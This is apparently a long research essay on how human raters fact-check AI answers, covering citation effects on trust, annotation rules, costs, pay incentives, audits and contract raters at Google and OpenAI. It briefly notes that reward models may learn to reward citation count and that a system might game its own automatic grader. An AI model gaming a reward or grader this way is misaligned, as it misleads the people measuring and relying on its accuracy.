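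Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. This difference is odd, because the two kinds of answer looked identical to anyone who didn't hover over a citation number. In their analysis, making the citations random lowered trust by 0.27 points. If only a tenth of the answers accounted for that drop, trust in them would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But answers whose random citations people had looked at still scored 7.55 on average. Some of the difference is therefore probably due to chance, such as more trusting people ending up in the group with relevant citations.

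Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues think people check when they are already suspicious, but seeing the address may have made them suspicious, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. People who had looked at a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less, although they had just seen the chatbot cite an irrelevant page.

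*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected around 12,000 votes from people comparing two AI systems that search the web. The number of citations influenced which answer people preferred, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between one citation and five, but each of their participants saw only one number of citations, while voters who see two answers side by side can notice that one has more.

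A reward model trained on such votes could come to give higher scores to answers with more citations, as Naboulsi's scoring model did. Nakano and colleagues raised a related concern about users in 2021, warning that citations made WebGPT look more authoritative and could lead people to rely on it too much.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

Raters may read supplied evidence less carefully if it comes with a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Raters from Prolific judged the accuracy of single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. They could search the web themselves, and most groups also had help from an AI assistant that had searched for evidence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Each group saw different parts of this work. The main results cover 280 sentences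 on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdict was right for only about 60% of them.

Raters who saw the search results and quotations, but not the assistant's verdict, judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when that verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% and unaided raters 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right (about 85%), but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Many of them evidently accepted the assistant's verdict even though the quotations were on the same screen and they were free to search.

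Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference, and Jain and colleagues suspect raters may have ignored them. The results came with web addresses and short previews, so raters still had to open the pages and find the relevant part, which is much of the work that supplied evidence is supposed to save them.

It isn't clear that the quotations saved raters any effort. Across all ten groups, including the one without help, raters judged about 14 sentences an hour, or one every four minutes. A later group that received quotations judged about 15 an hour. These raters spent roughly four times as long on a sentence as Liu's did, perhaps because the sentences were harder or because the raters were also doing their own searches. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether raters who received quotations searched less.

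The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped raters, and seeing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The quotations may have added little because practised raters had learned to find similar evidence on their own.

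## Tasks that require evidence for every claim

The raters in Google DeepMind's experiment could search, but they didn't have to show what they found. Other researchers have asked more of their raters. How much a rater has to do before calling a claim true depends on the exact wording of the task.

### From permission to proof

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, asked three graduate researchers to mark 1,800 short AI answers as true or false. The raters could consult search engines or online encyclopedias when uncertain, but every question came with a reference answer, which the guidelines made the main standard. For example, if the reference gives 1931 as the year the Harrow Point ferry service began and the model gives 1911, a rater can mark the answer false without searching. All three raters agreed on at least 97% of the answers, which probably reflects the shared reference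 more than any searching.

In *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators corrected critiques that GPT-4 had written of other models' answers. Because GPT-4 sometimes invents facts or overlooks false claims, the researchers "strongly" urged annotators to verify facts through internet searches for two of the nine kinds of task, question answering and general chat. Annotators earned about $5.69 an hour. The researchers inspected 5% of the work and had annotators revise it if the error rate was too high.

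Annotators revised about 25% of GPT-4's critiques of single answers, 35% of its comparisons and 48% of its corrected answers. These figures don't measure how often annotators searched, because someone could fix a clumsy sentence without looking anything up, or spend ten minutes confirming that a critique needed no changes. Lan and colleagues started from GPT-4's drafts because people who wrote critiques from scratch in a trial overlooked some obvious problems. But this meant that annotators saw GPT-4's verdict before they had looked at any evidence. Raters at Google DeepMind often accepted an AI assistant's wrong verdict in that situation.

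*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the strictest wording of the three. Six people judged single sentences from AI answers. The instructions said that they "may use Google search", but also that a sentence counts as factual "only if you can locate sources that corroborate all the claims". The second rule makes searching compulsory for any sentence that a rater wants to accept. To accept "The ferry leaves every 30 minutes in summer and the crossing takes 20 minutes", for example, a rater must find a source for the timetable and a source for the crossing time, even if they already know both.

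Rejecting a sentence takes less work than accepting one, because failing to find a source is enough. A rater who gives up after one query will mark an obscure but true sentence as nonfactual. The main text of the paper describes the instructions more loosely, as encouragement to search when unsure. Raters who understood them that way would have accepted sentences they felt sure about without searching, and the labels don't show whether a rater found a source or just felt sure.

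| | Rule on outside evidence | What the rater handed in | Record of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badshah and colleagues | Allowed when uncertain | True or false | None described |
| Lan and colleagues | Strongly urged in two of nine kinds of task | A score or a revised critique | None described, but researchers inspected 5% of the work |
| Chen and colleagues | Google optional, but "factual" requires sources for every claim | Factual, nonfactual or unable to decide | None described |

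### A link, a passage and the exact mistake

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* required annotators to submit their evidence. The researchers used 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Eleven models wrote 170 answers. A small language model then split the answers into claims, replacing pronouns with names and restoring missing details so that each claim made sense alone. For example, "The service started in 1911" would become "The Harrow Point ferry service started in 1911." This produced 1,913 usable claims, about 11 per answer.

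Splitting the answers into claims makes it harder to overlook one near the end, where de Langis's raters tended to skip words. In this task, raters would have to judge the ferry's founding year separately.

The annotators didn't search for evidence themselves, however. A language model wrote a search query for each claim, and the researchers ran it through Google's search service. They kept up to ten pages from a list of 1,397 approved domains, which included government sites, newspapers and large companies. They left out two fact-checking sites, whose articles might have revealed the verdict, and PDFs, which would have taken annotators too long to read.

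Three professional annotators each judged every claim. They read the question and the whole answer, then went through the pages in order and stopped as soon as they could decide. If the pages supported or refuted the claim, the annotators recorded the link and copied the passage they relied on. If the pages refuted the claim, they also marked the smallest piece of text that would have to change to make it true. For example, in "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee", they might mark "incurs a fee".

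Requiring raters to mark the mistake is useful because this is hard to fake. Someone clicking at random can paste a link to any page, as the August workers in the COVID-19 experiment did, but can't easily find a passage that contradicts a particular phrase. Anyone can also compare the phrase with the passage in a few seconds.

Annotators could still avoid this work by choosing "not enough information", which required no link or passage. After the researchers combined the verdicts, 29% of claims had this label. Many of these claims may have been impossible to settle from the pages, but the record would look the same whether an annotator read all ten pages or stopped after two.

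The guidelines also treated some negative claims differently, such as the claim that Japan's weather agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. If no page mentioned such an announcement, annotators marked the claim as supported, without a link. This is sensible because few pages would confirm such a claim directly, but it relies heavily on the automatic search having found the right ten pages.

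### When one annotator finds something and two don't

In Hosking and colleagues' study, a rater who looked up a claim and found it false could be outvoted by three who hadn't looked it up. The merging rule in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* prevents this. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" overrides "not enough information", even if only one of the three annotators chose it, because it comes with evidence. When annotators disagreed about whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim, the researchers used a majority vote. These rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

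Suppose one of the ten pages settles a claim, and each of the three annotators independently has a 50% chance of finding the passage. Under this rule, the claim gets a verdict if at least one of them finds it, which happens $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ of the time. A majority vote would require at least two of them to find it, so the claim would get a verdict only 50% of the time.

The rule also gives more weight to mistakes. If the pages don't settle a claim, and each annotator has a 5% chance of misreading a passage as decisive, the claim gets an unfounded verdict about 14% of the time, compared with less than 1% under a majority vote. The rule therefore suits annotators who sometimes miss evidence but rarely misread it. Because each verdict comes with a passage, the researchers could reduce these errors by having someone reread the passages behind verdicts that only one annotator gave.

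### What the 94% agreement tested

Two relabellers reread the passages behind 50 of the claims, and agreement across all the label sets was 94%. With so few claims, the true figure could plausibly be between about 84% and 98%.

The result slightly eases the concern that an answer's tone misleads annotators. The original annotators had read the whole answer, which might have made a false claim seem more believable, while the relabellers apparently saw only the claim and the passage.

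The relabelling doesn't test the search, though, because the relabellers were given the passage. It also probably can't recheck a verdict of "not enough information", since there is no passage to give them.

The paper's tests of AI models suggest how much easier it is to judge a claim once someone has found the relevant passage. Six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when they received the claim and the annotators' passage, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human labels. They scored between 0.46 and 0.71 when they received extracts from all the candidate pages instead. The drop was much smaller for the two commercial models than for the weakest open one. People may lose less than the models did, but the paper's results can't show this because its relabellers started with the passage.

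### Two people who can't see each other's answers

OpenAI used a stricter test to build SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), one rater wrote each question and supplied the answer with a link. A second rater then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and found one to three sources. OpenAI kept the question only if the answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

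Raters are much less tempted to judge by plausibility when the first answer is hidden. A rater who reads "The service started in 1911" can accept it because it sounds right, but one who is asked when the service started has to find out, because a guess is very unlikely to match the first person's answer.

The procedure needed this safeguard because of how OpenAI chose the questions. To make the test difficult, OpenAI had the first rater also judge four answers by its models and keep a question only if at least one was wrong. A rater whose own answer was wrong would easily meet this condition, because a correct model answer would look wrong. The selection therefore probably let in some bad reference answers, which the second rater had to catch.

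Requiring two websites is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and another site can repeat what Wikipedia says. Reputable sites can also contradict each other. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, so the accepted answer may depend on which pages the two raters opened.

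OpenAI then had a third rater answer 1,000 of the questions from scratch. Wei and colleagues traced 28 mismatches to real problems with the questions or reference answers, and estimated that about 3% of the set is faulty. The true share may be higher, since all three raters could have relied on the same mistaken page. Researchers at Google later built a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) list noisy and incorrect labels among the original's problems, and say they reconciled the sources as part of the fix.

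In six of the 1,000 cases, the third rater's answer contradicted the source they cited. That is a low rate, but it shows that a relevant link doesn't guarantee that the rater read the page correctly.

This method works only for questions with one short answer. Two people who independently explain how to deal with stress will write different things, and neither will have checked the claims in the other's answer.

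### Experts and their best effort

In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 484 people from 32 fields wrote questions based on their work and then judged long AI answers to them. All had formal education in their field and at least three years' experience. They rated each sentence separately on several points, including whether its citation supported it and whether "every word" was correct.

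The instructions required experts to open the link if it was the only evidence, but if a passage came with it, they judged support from the passage alone. For truth, the experts chose from five options, from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". Malaviya and colleagues call these labels a "best-effort judgement", which can include a search but doesn't require proof as Chen's rule does. The experts then rewrote the answers to make them accurate and well supported.

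Experts called just over half of the sentences definitely correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to be that confident in a short time. Experts spent an average of 13.83 minutes on an answer, which had about 5.8 sentences, so they spent roughly 2.4 minutes per sentence, including the rewriting. They earned $15 an hour, with bonuses if they took longer than expected, so a slow search didn't cost them money. They also may not have known the answers, because the researchers had asked them for questions they were curious about.

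Having five options helps because an expert who thinks a claim is probably right will usually mark it "true" if the only other choice is "false". When an expert marks a claim "probably correct", the developer knows it still needs checking and can pay someone else to search for evidence.

### Why one claim costs 12 cents and another $7.50

Min and colleagues paid $4 to label a biography of about 34 claims, or about 12 cents per claim. The rate in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* was $7.50 per claim, more than 60 times as much.

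| | Biographies (Min and colleagues) | Malaviya and colleagues | *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One claim | One sentence | One claim |
| Evidence supplied | Wikipedia | The answer's own citations | Up to ten web pages |
| Raters per unit | One, or two for 10% of biographies | One | Three |
| Time per rater | 17–28 seconds | 2.4 minutes, with rewriting | 3 minutes |
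| Hourly rate | $15–25 | $15 plus bonuses | About $50 |
| Cost per rater | $0.12 | $0.60 | $2.50 |

Three people judged each Japanese claim, which triples the price and is the most obvious difference between the first and last columns. Each also took about six to eleven times as long as Min's raters, who could reuse one Wikipedia page for dozens of claims. The Japanese annotators might need a different set of pages for each claim, had to copy out passages, and labelled how important each claim was to the question.

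The rest of the gap comes from the hourly rate. The researchers paid a Japanese annotation company about $14,600 for 294 hours of work, or $50 an hour. The annotators presumably earned less, because the company had to cover its own costs.

The paper describes its claims as verified "from scratch" because nobody had judged them before. But neither price covers any time raters might spend searching the open web. If each Japanese annotator had spent two more minutes looking for evidence, the cost at the same rate would have risen from $7.50 to about $12.50 per claim. Checking an answer with 11 claims would then cost nearly $140.

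A developer doesn't have to pay three annotators to check every claim. Only a quarter of the Japanese claims answered the question directly, and most of the others were background. One annotator could check every claim, and two more could check only the direct answers. For an answer with 11 claims, three of them direct, that would mean 17 verdicts instead of 33 and would roughly halve the cost. How much a developer can save this way depends on how many errors are minor, and an error about medicine can be serious even in a background remark.

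### When people disagree with an automatic grader

Because human checking is expensive, researchers increasingly use AI models as graders and people to test those graders. How much such a test shows depends on what the people looked at.

Chen and colleagues' system corrected itself while writing with help from VeriScore, the same automatic fact-checker that later graded it. The system might therefore have learned to get high scores without being more factual. To rule this out, they compared VeriScore's verdicts with those of the six human raters. Agreement was 0.65 for this system and 0.61 for a simpler one, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If half of the sentences were factual, either score would mean agreeing on about four in five.

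Agreement didn't fall, which is reassuring, but the comparison includes only 95 usable verdicts across both systems, too few to draw a conclusion from a difference of 0.04. It is also unclear how independent the raters were of VeriScore. VeriScore relies on Google results, so raters who searched Google may have seen the same mistaken pages, while those who didn't search were judging whether its verdicts sounded plausible.

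The automatic grader in *SAGE* also searches the web. It writes a query, summarises up to three results, checks what is still missing and searches again before giving a verdict. Badshah and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of their human raters, who had the reference answers. With a version of GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with the raters ranged from 0.26 to 0.39 without searching and from 0.56 to 0.91 with searching. Without searching, AI judges tended to accept wrong answers, much as people do. For example, when a model named the wrong singer for the theme song of the sitcom *Half & Half*, judges without web access accepted the answer, while the searching version found the right singer.

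Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the searching grader disagreed with the human majority. In 23 of them, the grader had misunderstood the question and written a poor query, and in 15 it had incomplete evidence. It is reasonable to treat the human verdict as correct in most of these cases, because the raters had a reference answer. But if the reference was out of date, a grader that found the current answer online could be counted as wrong.

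In ExpertQA, it is even less clear whether the experts or the automatic method was right. Malaviya and colleagues tested a method that looked up each claim on Google. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 at identifying the claims that experts considered true and 0.12 at identifying the rest. The method may well have missed many errors, but the low score also partly reflects claims that nobody had shown to be wrong, because the researchers counted claims as false when the expert had only answered "unsure".

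OpenAI's check of SimpleQA is more informative because the researchers examined every rejected answer by hand. SimpleQA's grader, a version of ChatGPT, only compares an answer with the reference and doesn't search. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its verdicts on AI answers and disagreed with two. The grader also checked the third rater's 1,000 answers and rejected 56.

| Reason for the mismatch | Answers |
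|---|---|
| The question or reference answer was faulty | 28 |
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The third rater's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The third rater contradicted their own source | 6 |

The grader rejected 56 of the third rater's answers, but the rater was at fault in only 13 of those cases. The other 43 answers were right or had no single right answer, and a company that automatically marked down raters for disagreeing with the grader would have penalised this rater for them. The grader made very few mistakes overall, yet it was wrong in more than a quarter of the rejections. Nearly all of the rater's answers were correct, so even a small rate of false alarms made up a large share of the rejections.

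## Experiments that pay people to be accurate

If a form requires a link, raters will supply one whether or not they care about the answer. A bonus for correct verdicts leaves the method up to them, so it tests whether they look things up when being right earns them money. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments of this kind in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*. They used Facebook posts about science instead of AI answers, and told participants that they could leave the page before giving a verdict.

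### Double pay for the right verdict

The researchers recruited British residents through Prolific and showed each of them a single post, which linked to an article about climate change, COVID-19 or health. Participants rated the scientific validity of its claims from 1 ("definitely invalid") to 6 ("definitely valid") and earned £0.70 for about five minutes' work. Some were offered another £0.70 if their rating matched the researchers' own, although any rating on the correct half of the scale won the bonus. Another group had no bonus but first saw a pop-up with fact-checkers' tips, such as searching for the claim on other sites and looking past the first search results.

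A script recorded how long participants spent on and off the page and which of the post's links they clicked. Afterwards, participants reported whether and how they had searched. Panizza and colleagues counted participants as using fact-checking techniques only if they had used a search engine and looked beyond the first results.

The first experiment had 2,384 usable participants and nine posts, some from well-known sources such as the BBC. The second had 3,003 participants, six posts from little-known sources, and an extra group that received both the bonus and the tips.

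| Second experiment | Neither | Bonus | Tips | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time on the post | 33 s | 48 s | 34 s | 58 s |
| Used fact-checking techniques (estimate) | 4% | 7% | 11% | 20% |
| Correct verdicts | 64.6% | 71.2% | 66.2% | 72.9% |

The estimates in the second row are approximate because they were calculated backwards from the published statistical model. The bonus roughly doubled the use of these techniques, but more than nine in ten people who could double their pay didn't use them. Ordinary searching was more common than these techniques. The sample sizes in the analysis suggest that about a quarter of participants, across all four groups, left the page without clicking any of the post's links.

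Some participants said they had searched when they hadn't. In the group with neither bonus nor tips, 22% of those who reported using the techniques had never left the page, compared with 15% in the bonus group. The bonus still had a clear effect after the researchers corrected for these false reports.

The effect on accuracy was less consistent. In the first experiment, the share of correct verdicts was 78.2% without a bonus and 80.1% with one. That difference could easily be chance, although people with a bonus gave more extreme ratings when they were right. Six of the nine posts in that experiment were valid, so someone who called every post valid would have been right 67% of the time. In the second experiment, the bonus raised the share of correct verdicts by 6.6 percentage points.

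The tips increased searching more than the bonus did but improved accuracy less, so searching can't be the main reason the bonus worked. According to the researchers' analysis, fact-checking techniques account for only about a seventh of the bonus's effect on a score that also rewarded confidence in correct verdicts. The rest may come from quick searches that didn't meet the strict definition, opening the linked article, or reading the post more carefully.

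The improvement was also expensive. In the second experiment, 71.2% of the bonus group earned the extra £0.70, which comes to about £50 per 100 verdicts. That paid for 6.6 more correct verdicts, at roughly £7.50 each. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, $7.50 paid for three professionals to judge a claim and record their evidence.

Participants rarely checked sources they trusted. Among those who saw the tips in the first experiment, 20% used the techniques when they didn't know the source and 7% when the source was one most people trusted. Trust helped them here because all the posts from trusted sources were valid. Two posts covered the same scientific article, and 91% of participants judged the BBC's version correctly, compared with 77% for the *Daily Mail*'s.

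### When a reward leads to a search

A bonus for accuracy can't help much if the answer is hard to find. In *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019) asked about 3,700 Germans to estimate two kinds of figures, and offered some respondents a reward worth about €0.33 for a roughly correct answer. One was average public spending per school student, which the German statistical office publishes. The other was average earnings with and without a degree, which the researchers calculated themselves.

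The reward made people take longer over both questions, but it improved their answers only on school spending. More people gave the exact figures that appeared at the top of search results, which suggests they had looked the answer up. In a separate experiment, Grewenig and colleagues offered no reward but encouraged people to use a search engine. Answers on school spending improved by about the same amount.

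The researchers also told another group that a correct answer was important to them. This changed neither the answers nor the time people took. In its printed instructions for InstructGPT's raters, OpenAI similarly asked for truthful answers without mentioning a search. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's raters had jobs to keep and the German participants were answering a survey.

Rewards do not always increase checking. In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025) asked 662 Americans on Prolific to judge 18 news items. Half of the participants could click a button up to nine times to reveal whether an item was true. People on a flat $3 fee used the button for 40.1% of items, and people who could also earn $0.20 per correct verdict used it for 38.8%. A $1 bonus in a later version made no significant difference either.

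The limit of nine clicks may explain part of this result. People on the flat fee used about seven clicks on average, so many probably reached the limit and couldn't have checked more for any bonus. A click also takes almost no effort, whereas a web search takes time that a bonus can pay for. Bodishtianu and colleagues found that people used the button less for news they had already heard and for items that seemed easy to judge.

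People don't seem to have been good at choosing which items to check. Without the button, they judged 53.6% of items correctly. If people on the flat fee had used it on a random 40.1% of items and judged the rest as well as before, they would have been right about

$$0.401 + 0.599 \times 0.536 = 72.2\%$$

of the time. Their actual score was 72.1%. They may have picked the right items and sometimes disbelieved the button, but the simpler explanation is that their doubts were a poor guide to their mistakes. That is a problem for instructions that tell raters to search when they are unsure.

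### Searching that nobody asked for

Researchers who run political surveys want to know what people remember, but some people look up the answers, which is the opposite of the problem AI companies have. Their studies give an idea of how often people search when nobody tells or pays them to.

In *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys*, Clifford and Jerit (2016) asked people in ten samples whether they had got help with factual questions. Between 24% and 41% of students said yes, compared with 14% of a YouGov panel, 14% of university staff, and only 4–7% of Mechanical Turk workers. Clifford and Jerit think pay explains much of the gap between students and workers, because workers who spend time searching lose money they could earn on the next task, while students lose nothing. Students may also care more about appearing to know about politics.

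Mechanical Turk workers might have been less willing to admit searching, for fear of losing their pay. To test this, Clifford and Jerit asked some workers to promise not to look anything up. Fewer of these workers reported searching (1.5% instead of 6.6%), but their scores on the questions didn't fall significantly. If many had been searching secretly, the promise should have lowered their scores.

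Records of page switching give similarly low figures for the German public. In *Relying on External Information Sources When Answering Knowledge Questions in Web Surveys*, Gummer and Kunz (2022) recorded whether 2,247 people left the survey page during three factual questions. Between 3% and 9% left during each question, and 88.8% never left.

| Question | Left the page: multiple choice | Left the page: typed answer | Correct if they stayed | Correct if they left |
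|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout at the last election | 3.1% | 7.9% | 59% | 85% |
| Share of votes needed to enter parliament | 3.3% | 4.5% | 66% | 77% |
| Number of unemployed people | 5.8% | 9.0% | 38% | 76% |

People who left the page answered more accurately, which suggests that many were looking for the answer. They were also better educated and more interested in the survey, but Gummer and Kunz still found a link between leaving the page and answering correctly after accounting for those differences.

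People left more often when they had to type an answer than when they could pick one from a list, though the difference on the second question could be due to chance. Rating an AI answer is even easier than picking from a list, because the rater only has to accept the answer the model supplied.

YouGov's *The Myth of Cheating on Self-Completed Surveys* (2012) reports an even lower figure, based on browser histories, which show which pages someone opened, not just that they left the survey. Of 505 people who had answered a survey on a computer, only two had looked up answers. But the researchers downloaded the histories from the machines after each interview, and people may search less in that setting than at home.

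These respondents had less reason to search than raters do, since nobody hired them to find errors and many survey designers would rather they didn't search. But searching was also less work for them, because they answered only a handful of questions, each with one short answer, while an AI answer can contain ten claims. Among the students Clifford and Jerit surveyed, those who admitted searching typically took 27 seconds per question, compared with 13 for the others. Few claims in a long AI answer can be checked that quickly, and a rater may have to repeat the work a few minutes later.

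Requests not to search can work well, depending on the wording. In the largest student sample, 41% of students who got no request admitted searching. This fell to 22% with a sympathetic request, 16% with the request and a 30-second timer, and 10% when students were asked to promise not to search and had to answer "yes" or "no". *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys* found that strongly worded instructions cut searching by about two-thirds. Also asking for a promise and reminding anyone caught searching halved the remaining rate, to 3%.

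A company could ask raters to promise to search, but these results don't show that it would work. Keeping that promise would take effort every time, unlike keeping a promise not to search, which saves effort.

### What higher pay buys

Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the Performance of Crowds*, found that workers on Mechanical Turk who earned more per task completed more tasks but did not do them any better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more generously paid than the others. Paying workers only for a completed batch (a quota) produced better work for less money than paying them for each item (a piece rate).

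Chen, Ho and Kim (2008), in *Knowledge Market Design*, got a similar result from people paid to look things up. They posted real questions on Google Answers, where customers paid for researched answers. Higher prices led to longer answers, but not better ones. People with a good reputation on the site gave better answers.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay can improve quality on some tasks. They paid 1,000 workers $0.50 each to find 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had inserted in an article. Workers offered a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that others found caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. An unconditional $1 bonus had the same effect but cost more, at $1.50 per worker compared with an average of $0.97 for the conditional bonus.

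Ho and colleagues attribute the effect of the unconditional bonus to workers' fear of having their work rejected. On Mechanical Turk, a client can refuse to pay for bad work, which also lowers the worker's approval rating. Workers stand to lose more when a task pays more. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found at least one mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. In earlier studies, workers may already have known what standard they had to meet, or the tasks may have been so easy that extra effort made little difference.

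A bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect, but workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. Bonuses also worked when workers had to spot differences between pictures, but not when they transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. Workers who took longer did better on the spelling and picture tasks, but not on the transcriptions. Ho and colleagues suggest first running a small trial with a flat fee to check whether slower workers do better. If they don't, a bonus is unlikely to help.

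More effort may or may not make fact-checking more accurate. Panizza's participants were more accurate when they took longer, and a little effort is enough to find a published figure for school spending. But the workers in the COVID-19 experiment spent 40% less time per statement by the end of the task without becoming less accurate. Wen's programming students spent nine minutes on each program and still accepted almost half of the wrong ones. A bonus can get raters to search more, but those who search badly may need training.

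To pay raters for correct verdicts, a company also needs someone who knows which verdicts are correct, and companies hire raters partly because nobody knows yet. A cheaper option is to reward agreement. Shaw and colleagues (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, found that workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting what other workers would answer. Rewarding agreement is risky for factual claims, though. If most raters wrongly believe that coughing stops a heart attack, a rater who looks it up and disagrees will lose the bonus.

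### When an audit makes checking worthwhile

Ho and colleagues describe a worker's choice with a formula. A worker who produces work of quality $q$ expects to gain

$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q),$$

where $p$ is the base pay, $b$ is the bonus and $c(q)$ is the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses about getting paid. The same reasoning shows how severe an audit has to be before checking facts is worth a rater's time.

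As an invented example, suppose a task pays $1.00 for choosing the better of two AI answers. Reading them takes two minutes, and checking their facts takes three more, so a rater who checks earns $12 an hour and one who doesn't earns $30. The company limits how many tasks each rater gets per day, and the rater can earn $12 an hour elsewhere, so the three minutes spent checking could earn $0.60 in other work.

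The company audits a share $a$ of tasks and imposes a penalty $F$ on ratings that fail. If an unchecked rating fails an audit with probability $u$ and a checked one with probability $k$, checking pays when

$$a(u-k)F > 0.60.$$

Auditors could look for evidence, such as a relevant page and passage for each important claim. Assume that an unchecked rating always fails this audit and a checked one always passes. If they audit one task in 20, the penalty has to exceed $0.60 ÷ 0.05 = $12, the pay for 12 tasks. Auditors could instead look only at whether the rater chose the right answer. Raters who don't check are often right anyway, so assume that 30% of unchecked ratings and 10% of checked ones fail.

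| What the audit looks for | 1 task in 20 | 1 task in 5 | Every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | $12 | $3 | $0.60 |
| Wrong choice | $60 | $15 | $3 |

Withholding the $1.00 payment for a task is too weak a penalty in most of these cases. It would work only if the company audited more than 60% of tasks for evidence, and wouldn't work if the company audited for wrong choices instead, even if it audited every task.

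Large penalties for wrong choices also hurt careful raters. If the penalty is $60 and one task in 20 is audited, a rater who checks everything but still gets 10% of tasks wrong loses an average of $0.30 per task (0.05 × 0.10 × $60). That reduces their pay from $12 to $8.40 an hour, so they would do better to work elsewhere. Auditing raters' evidence instead of their choices avoids this problem if the auditor opens the links. In the COVID-19 experiment, the August workers supplied a link with every verdict, but many of the links were irrelevant.

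The company could replace the penalty with a bonus of just over $12 for every audited task that has good evidence. This would give raters the same incentive but cost the company an average of $0.60 more per task. Penalties look cheaper only because the $1.00 fee in this example already covers five minutes of work at $12 an hour. If the fee covered only the two minutes of reading, raters who checked would earn less than they could elsewhere, and a threat to dismiss them would have little effect.

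Raters also have to believe that their work may be audited. Ho's workers tried harder when they were unsure what standard they had to meet, so a new rater may check more than the real risk justifies. That caution may not last, because if one task in 20 is audited at random, a rater who checks nothing has a 36% chance of finishing the first 20 tasks without an audit, and may conclude that no one is auditing the work.

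A rater paid by the hour no longer loses $0.60 by spending three minutes on checking. But if the company also sets a target of 30 tasks an hour, the rater has only two minutes per task, which is not enough for a three-minute check.

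## Contract raters at Google and OpenAI

Targets like this are common in commercial rating work. Google and OpenAI hire raters through outsourcing firms, and many of these workers can't speak openly about their jobs. Public information about the work comes from leaked documents, company statements and mostly anonymous accounts from workers. None of these sources includes a figure for how often raters look things up, and neither do the statements reporters quoted from Google and from Mercor, a firm that supplies raters to OpenAI. The sources show which rules raters worked under, how much time they had and what could make them lose their jobs.

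### When raters could no longer skip a subject

GlobalLogic is an outsourcing firm whose workers rate answers by Gemini. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarised a TechCrunch report on a change in the firm's internal guidelines. The old guidelines told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked the "critical expertise" to rate it, for example in coding or maths. The new guidelines said raters "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Instead, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it had harmful content that required a special consent form.

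One anonymous contractor objected that skipping a task was supposed to pass it to "someone better". Google replied in a statement that raters judge style and format as well as content. It added that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said the new rule would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were only rating the parts they understood.

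Whether that is right depends on what Google does with the notes. Suppose a former teacher compares two answers about the dose of a blood-pressure drug. She can't judge the dose, so she picks the answer with the clearer table and adds a note. Her rating does no harm if Google leaves it out of its measures of medical accuracy. But if Google keeps the rating and ignores the note, it treats her preference for a table as a judgment about the dose.

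This matters even if Google uses the ratings only for measurement. In a hypothetical set of 100 medical answers, 20 are wrong. Doctors rate half of the answers and catch eight of the ten errors in their half. Raters who accept whatever they don't understand rate the other half and catch none. Google would then measure an error rate of 8%, when doctors rating all 100 answers would have found 16%.

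The word "directly" in Google's statement also matters, because in RLHF, ratings influence the assistant only indirectly, through the reward model. The rest of the statement suggests that Google uses these ratings for testing, but it doesn't rule out an indirect role in training.

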